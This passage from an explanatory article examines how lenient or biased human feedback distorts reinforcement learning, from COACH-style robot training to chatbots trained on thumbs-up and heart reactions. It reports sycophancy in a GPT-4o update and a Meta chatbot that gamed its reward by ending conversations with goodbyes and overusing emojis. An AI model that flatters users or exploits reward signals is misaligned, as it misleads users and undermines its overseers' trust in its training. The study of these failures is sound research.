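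The shift was towards criticism, subtracting 1 from the reward at each step. This exactly cancels the 1 point that the robot's standard reward includes for each step it stays upright, so the robot had less reason to avoid falling, which would end the episode. The experiment did not test a shift towards praise, which would give the robot more reason to stay upright even if it hardly moved forward.

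In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left the rewards unchanged but randomly reversed the sign of the advantage. This resembles a trainer who is as likely to swap praise for criticism as criticism for praise. Reversing 30% of the signs had weak or inconsistent effects. At 50%, when the signs carried no information, the hopping robot's true reward fell by 53% to 84%. Uninformative feedback can therefore destroy what an agent has already learned, as well as stop it from improving.

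### Filtering out suspicious feedback

The unbiased correction changes the value of every signal, even if most are accurate. Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, instead try to find the mistaken signals by adding a filter to Deep COACH, the neural-network version of COACH.

The filter is a classifier that predicts whether an action will receive praise or criticism. Li and colleagues first train it on a small set of accurate feedback, often 25 to 40 examples. As the agent learns, the program takes a batch of stored feedback and ranks the signals by how well they fit the classifier's predictions. If the designer expects 30% of signals to be wrong, the program keeps the 70% that fit best. It also reverses some of the worst-fitting signals, turning praise into criticism and vice versa. Both the agent and the classifier then learn from the filtered batch.

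Li and colleagues tested the method with a scripted trainer that praised an action only if an expert policy would have chosen it. They reversed 30% or 40% of this feedback at random and ran each test ten times. The errors were symmetric, and the program was given the error rate.

With unlimited feedback, ordinary Deep COACH could learn to balance a pole even when 40% of the signals were wrong, though slowly. With limited feedback, its performance got worse over time. CANDERE-COACH learned well at 30% noise and less steadily at 40%. In the harder task of landing a spacecraft, CANDERE-COACH did better than Deep COACH at both noise levels, but at 40% it ended below the 200 points that count as success.

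The classifier can improve as it learns from filtered feedback. In the pole task with 30% noise, a version that did not reverse any signals raised the share of correct feedback from 70% to about 95%. The full method still worked when 10% or 20% of the initial examples were wrong, but performance began to decline at 30%.

The filter could worsen a lenient trainer's bias. Suppose the example trainer judges 100 right and 100 wrong actions, giving praise 155 times and criticism 45 times. Of these 200 signals, 65 are wrong, which is within the range of error rates that Li and colleagues tested. But if the classifier has learned mainly that praise is common, the criticisms will fit its predictions worst. The program will then discard them or turn them into praise, although 40 of the 45 are correct.

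The initial set of accurate feedback may prevent this by teaching the classifier which actions deserve criticism. But the designer could also use the same actions to test the trainer and estimate a and b. For future work, Li and colleagues list tests with people and errors that are more common in one direction.

More recent research also tests methods against random errors, but with trainers who say which of two pieces of behaviour is better. *STAIR* (2025) used a simulated trainer who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. A trainer who compares two actions can't praise both, so comparisons avoid a general surplus of praise, but the trainer may still prefer an endearing mistake to the right action.

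### Rescaling a trainer's scores

A lenient trainer can still distinguish good actions from bad ones by giving them different scores, such as 9 and 6 out of 10. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) introduces STEADY, a method that uses these differences regardless of which part of the scale the trainer prefers.

STEADY sorts scores into a positive and a negative group. It puts each of the first 20 scores in the positive group if it is above the average of those 20, and in the negative group otherwise. It then adds each new score to whichever group would leave the two groups further apart, and moves extreme scores between the groups if the groups overlap too much. Finally, it gives more weight to scores on the far side of their group from the other group, and less weight to scores between the two groups.

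Yu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge a robot arm trying to press a button. Half chose "good" or "bad", and the other half gave scores from 0 to 10. Each person saw 100 short clips and then, without being told, the same 100 again. On average, people who chose "good" or "bad" gave a clip the same answer both times in 76% of cases. Those who gave scores repeated the exact number only 25% of the time, but were within two points of it 78% of the time.

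The researchers then used each person's feedback to train a TAMER agent and ran each agent ten times on the real robot. The highest possible total reward was 14 and the lowest −50. The table shows how much higher the average total reward was with STEADY than with each alternative.

| Alternative to STEADY | Advantage of STEADY (points) |
|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 4.22 |
| Scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
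| Scores above 5 count as positive, the rest as negative | 4.99 |
| Scores above the average of recent scores count as positive, the rest as negative | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Yu and colleagues added no artificial errors, so all the noise came from the people giving feedback. They did not test separately whether STEADY corrects excessive praise.

STEADY should handle a constant offset well. If a trainer adds two points to every score, both groups move up together and the labels stay the same, as long as no scores are capped at the top of the scale. Subtracting a fixed 5 from every score, by contrast, would turn a lenient trainer's 6 for a bad action into weak praise. But STEADY will reinforce a wrong action that gets a 9, because the score is its only evidence of whether the action was right. And because it always sorts scores into two groups, it may treat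 the lower scores of a robot that does everything well as criticism. The clips did not test this case because they showed three successful attempts and three failures.

The repeated clips also showed that people's standards can change during a session. Although the robot's behaviour was identical, 48 of the 90 participants judged it more favourably on average the second time, by at least half a point on the 10-point scale or five percentage points in the share of "good" answers. Another 26 became less favourable by at least as much. Error rates measured at the start of training could therefore soon be out of date.

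Showing trainers their own earlier judgements might reduce this drift. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), people scored a robot's attempts while seeing four earlier attempts and the scores they had given them, which they could revise. About 300 scores were enough to train a good policy for pressing a button. Seeing earlier scores could help a trainer stay consistent, but if those scores were too generous, it could also make the trainer more likely to repeat the mistake.

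## Language models trained on users' approval

Users can train a chatbot much as people trained Sophie, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. The company uses these ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how much users would like a given answer. It then uses reinforcement learning to make the chatbot's language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

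A language model's action is normally a whole answer, and the program scores each answer separately. Because the program doesn't add up praise over a conversation, false praise is a bigger problem than positive circuits. In a chatbot, false praise often goes to answers that flatter the user or agree with them too readily, a behaviour called sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

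OpenAI wrote in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

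The ratings are therefore a likely cause, but perhaps not the only one. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. The model did well on standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. The user trial was not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the training, and people who reward flattery during training will also reward it in a trial.

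OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to experts' impressions, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if users liked the model. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, but did not say it would stop training on ratings.

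### What Meta gained from heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured the effects of giving users' approval more weight. They used the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, but hearts predicted whether new users would stay. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings.

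The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They combined its scores with those of two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
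| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The smaller gain has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 1% to 19%, and even that is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats all prompts as independent even though one user can send many.

Both versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, even when the user was typing gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Praise made the chatbot try to end conversations too early, whereas surplus praise kept the robot in Knox and Stone's grid from finishing its task.

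The reward model for hearts also gave low scores to some justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for answers that also score well on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores.

Another problem is that the training counted every message without a heart as a negative example. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that satisfied users are less likely to react to some good answers than to others. The training would therefore favor a warm goodbye that got a heart over a clear explanation that the user appreciated silently.

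### How skewed users' ratings are

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 564,000 ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found that 79.8% were thumbs-up. That is a larger share of positive feedback than Sophie received, but it doesn't by itself show that users are too generous.

Sharma and colleagues used a language model to identify conversations that could distort users' beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Users who had already acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that conflicted with their own values gave ratings well below average, and many expressed regret. But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings. The study could not show how the same users would have rated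 a different answer.

Ratings can also be skewed towards criticism, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to respond. In an example from Morandi and Viswanathan, 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. Under their assumptions about how often each group responds, the true share of good answers could be between about 30% and 70%.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used ratings more cautiously in 15 versions of a model for chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was based on trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of answers. Meta also trained a model to predict thumbs-up ratings, but it gave higher scores to farewells and flattery. Meta used this model only to help choose good answers for the chatbot to imitate, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

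Relying on annotators did not prevent every problem. The reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, an unusually high win rate, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. In a trial with real users, one measure of engagement fell by 2.9%, and the chatbot overused emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now try to keep the win rate below 65%.

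### What comparisons and group averages cancel

Two common parts of training already remove a rater's general leniency. One is to ask which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and assumes that

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If a rater adds the same amount to both rewards, the difference doesn't change. The amount can even vary between prompts.

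The other is to subtract a group average. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the language model writes several answers to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the group's average from each score. This average is a baseline, like the running average that can help COACH, except that the program calculates it separately for each prompt. When Nie and colleagues switched to GRPO from a method that learns from pairs, the breadth of users' engagement rose by 1.5%.

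Neither method removes the extra approval that raters give to flattery. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model writes a candid answer, a vague one and a flattering one. The table shows the scores from an accurate rater, a lenient rater who adds 2 points to every answer, and a second lenient rater who adds those 2 points plus another 6 for flattery.

| | Accurate rater | Lenient rater | Lenient rater who likes flattery |
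|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Vague answer | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Flattering answer | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Group average | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Candid, minus average | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Vague, minus average | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Flattering, minus average | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Chance of preferring candid to flattering | 98% | 98% | 12% |

The first two raters would teach the model the same thing, but the third would teach it to flatter. A second source of reward can prevent the flattery if it has enough weight. If the company took a weighted average of the first and third raters' scores, the candid answer would score higher than the flattering one as long as the third rater's weight was below two thirds. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o fits this pattern: the primary reward limited sycophancy until other signals weakened its influence.

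Each user normally rates a single answer to their own prompt, so the ratings don't come in pairs. But a reward model trained on the ratings can score several answers to one prompt, and the program can then subtract the average from each score. To test how much accuracy a reward model loses without pairs, Han and colleagues kept only one answer from each pair in a public data set and labelled it good or bad. Their model was only about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs.

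If OpenAI's training included such a subtraction, users' general tendency to press thumbs-up would have cancelled out. The harm would then have come from the extra approval users gave to flattering answers.

Comparisons can also introduce bias. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), raters scored single answers from 1 to 5 but rarely varied their scores within a session, so the researchers asked them to compare each answer with the one before. This forced raters to express a preference, but they preferred the current answer 70% of the time.

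*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces how raters' preference for agreeable answers can pass from their comparisons into the reward model, and how reinforcement learning then strengthens it. The proposed remedy prevents training from making the model agree more with users' stated views, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. Designers can use this remedy only if they already know about the bias.

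Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would correct the bias in users' ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that could undermine users' judgement, and used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. This did not substantially change the share of such answers, so the reward model neither reproduced nor counteracted the strong preference for them that users' raw ratings suggest.

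### KTO: learning from separate good and bad labels

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model directly on answers labelled good or bad, without pairs of answers or a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

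For each labelled answer y to a prompt x, KTO calculates

r = ln[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

where π is the current model and π₀ is a copy from before training. A positive r means that the answer has become more likely. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the current model's own answers, which measures how far the model has moved overall. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

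good answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

bad answer: λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀)).

The number β controls how quickly the loss levels off, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights on good and bad labels. The reference point z₀ discourages crude changes, because making a good answer more likely doesn't help if z₀ rises just as much. Removing the reference point lowered the score on a set of mathematics problems by 4.0 percentage points.

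However, the reference point does not correct for lenient users, because it depends on how the model's probabilities have changed, not on how often users press thumbs-up.

The two weights compensate for unequal numbers of labels. With n_D good and n_U bad labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that λ_D n_D/(λ_U n_U) is between 1 and 1.5. To test this, they discarded 90% of the good examples, which left one for every ten bad ones, and set λ_D to 13.33 and λ_U to 1. The resulting model still did better than one trained on the full data with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that learns from pairs.

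Another test used only one answer per prompt, which reduced the data by 72%. Judges preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for a DPO model trained on all the pairs. The confidence intervals overlap, so this result shows only that KTO can do about as well without pairs.

Having unequal numbers of good and bad labels is a different problem from having wrong labels. If a chatbot gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, accurate users will produce nine good labels for each bad one, all correct. If it gives 500 of each, the example trainer, who praises 95% of right actions and 60% of wrong ones, will label 775 answers good, 300 of them wrongly. The test with discarded data created an imbalance without adding errors, but it left more bad labels than good ones, whereas lenient users produce more good ones.

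The weights can still help with false praise. Minimizing the average loss raises an answer's probability when pλ_D is greater than (1 − p)λ_U, where p is the share of that answer's labels that are good. With equal weights, the threshold for p is 50%, so the example trainer's feedback would reinforce wrong answers as well as right ones. If half the answers are right and the designer sets λ_D n_D equal to λ_U n_U, the threshold rises to 77.5%, the overall share of praise, so right answers become more likely and wrong ones less likely.

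At the upper end of the recommended range, the threshold would be about 70%, which would also work. But if only 10% of the answers were right, that setting would lower the threshold to 54%, and the model would learn from the false praise.

One pair of weights also can't correct for leniency that varies by topic. Suppose users approve 98% of good answers and 90% of bad ones in chats about relationships. Both rates are above the 77.5% threshold, so KTO would reinforce both kinds of answer. Comparing two answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem. KTO would also reinforce flattery that users approve too often, just as COACH would learn the robot's endearing wave.

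Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO handles mislabelled examples well because it largely ignores labels that conflict strongly with what the model has learned. This helps if errors are isolated. But if most users approve of flattery, the model will learn that flattering answers are good, and the rare thumbs-down on such an answer will conflict with what it has learned. KTO could then ignore this accurate feedback, much as CANDERE-COACH's filter could discard a lenient trainer's criticism.

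### Checking a large biased sample against a small trusted one

A company can correct systematic errors if it has some labels it trusts. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, developed such a correction for training that relies on an AI judge. The judge cheaply compares many pairs of answers, and people compare a much smaller number. The AI judge also labels the pairs that people have compared, so the program can measure its errors:

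corrected loss = A − B.

A is the average training loss on the large sample, using the AI's labels. B is the average difference, on the small sample, between the loss with the AI's labels and the loss with human labels.

The same idea works for a simple percentage. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer of two summaries in 70% of a large sample. In a small sample that people also judged, the AI picks the longer summary 72% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. The AI's estimated error is 22 percentage points, and subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected figure of 48% for the large sample.

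If the two samples contain different kinds of answers, the program gives more weight to trusted examples that resemble the large sample. The method is called DB-DPO (Debiased DPO) when applied to DPO. A second method, DIPO, makes the same kind of correction to the estimated probability that people prefer the new model's answers to the old model's. It doesn't rely on the Bradley–Terry model.

The theory assumes that both samples use the same mix of prompts, that the small sample covers the kinds of answers found in the large one, and that the human comparisons are independent and reflect the preferences the designer wants. The AI judge can be biased, but the more errors it makes, the more human labels are needed. Under the stronger of two sets of conditions, the part of the error bound that comes from the small sample is proportional to √(ν/n), where ν is the rate at which the judge and people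 disagree and n is the number of human comparisons. Halving the disagreement rate therefore reduces this part as much as doubling n.

Xia and colleagues tested the methods with deliberately biased AI judges that agreed with the trusted labels 63% to 67% of the time. About 20% of the training pairs had trusted labels. The table compares DB-DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the mixture of labels and with DPO trained only on trusted labels.

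| Task | Judge's bias | Mixed labels | DB-DPO | Trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (average score) | Prefers the first answer | 92.6% | 95.6% | 97.5% |
| Summaries (win rate) | Prefers longer answers | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue (win rate) | Prefers answers its own model finds likely | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO closed between 29% and 61% of the gap. Even with 5% trusted labels, it raised the win rate for summaries from 67.1% to 69.5%. The results come from one trained model per method, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. The trusted labels also came from AI models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue. The tests therefore show that the method can correct one AI's labels towards another's, but not how well it works with human labels.

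The apparent benefit depended on which model judged the results. For summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% when the judge was Haiku, which had also supplied the trusted labels. When a GPT model was the judge, the win rate fell slightly, from 67.7% to 67.0%. The correction moves a model towards the preferences of whoever provides the trusted labels, including any that others don't share.

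### Using trusted labels to correct lenient users

The same method could work with users' ratings instead of the AI's labels. Experts would judge a sample of answers that users had already rated, and the program would estimate the users' errors from the differences. This would correct the ratings only for the kinds of answers that users choose to rate. To cover other answers, the company could train a model to predict users' ratings and compare its predictions with experts' judgements.

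Very lenient ratings may add little to the experts' judgements. Suppose the example trainer has rated a huge number of answers, half of them right, and accurate experts check 400. The corrected estimate of the share of right answers has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, the same as if the company used only the experts' 400 judgements. Giving the trainer's ratings half their normal weight in the correction would reduce the variance by about 18%. If the trainer praised only 20% of wrong answers instead of 60%, the ordinary correction, without this reweighting, would roughly halve the variance.

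The trusted sample must also be free of the bias it is supposed to correct. Suppose users approve 90% of flattering answers, although only 30% deserve approval. If the experts approve 50%, the correction removes 40 of the 60 percentage points of error. If the experts like flattery as much as the users do, the correction is zero, however many answers they check.

Experts may be less susceptible because the answers don't flatter them personally, but they could still prefer an agreeable tone. They can check factual answers against reliable sources. For personal advice, a company could ask users to rate it again after they have seen the consequences. Users who regretted following Claude's advice gave low ratings, which suggests that asking again would reveal some false praise. It would not help with users who came to believe something false, because they still approved of the conversations that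 misled them.
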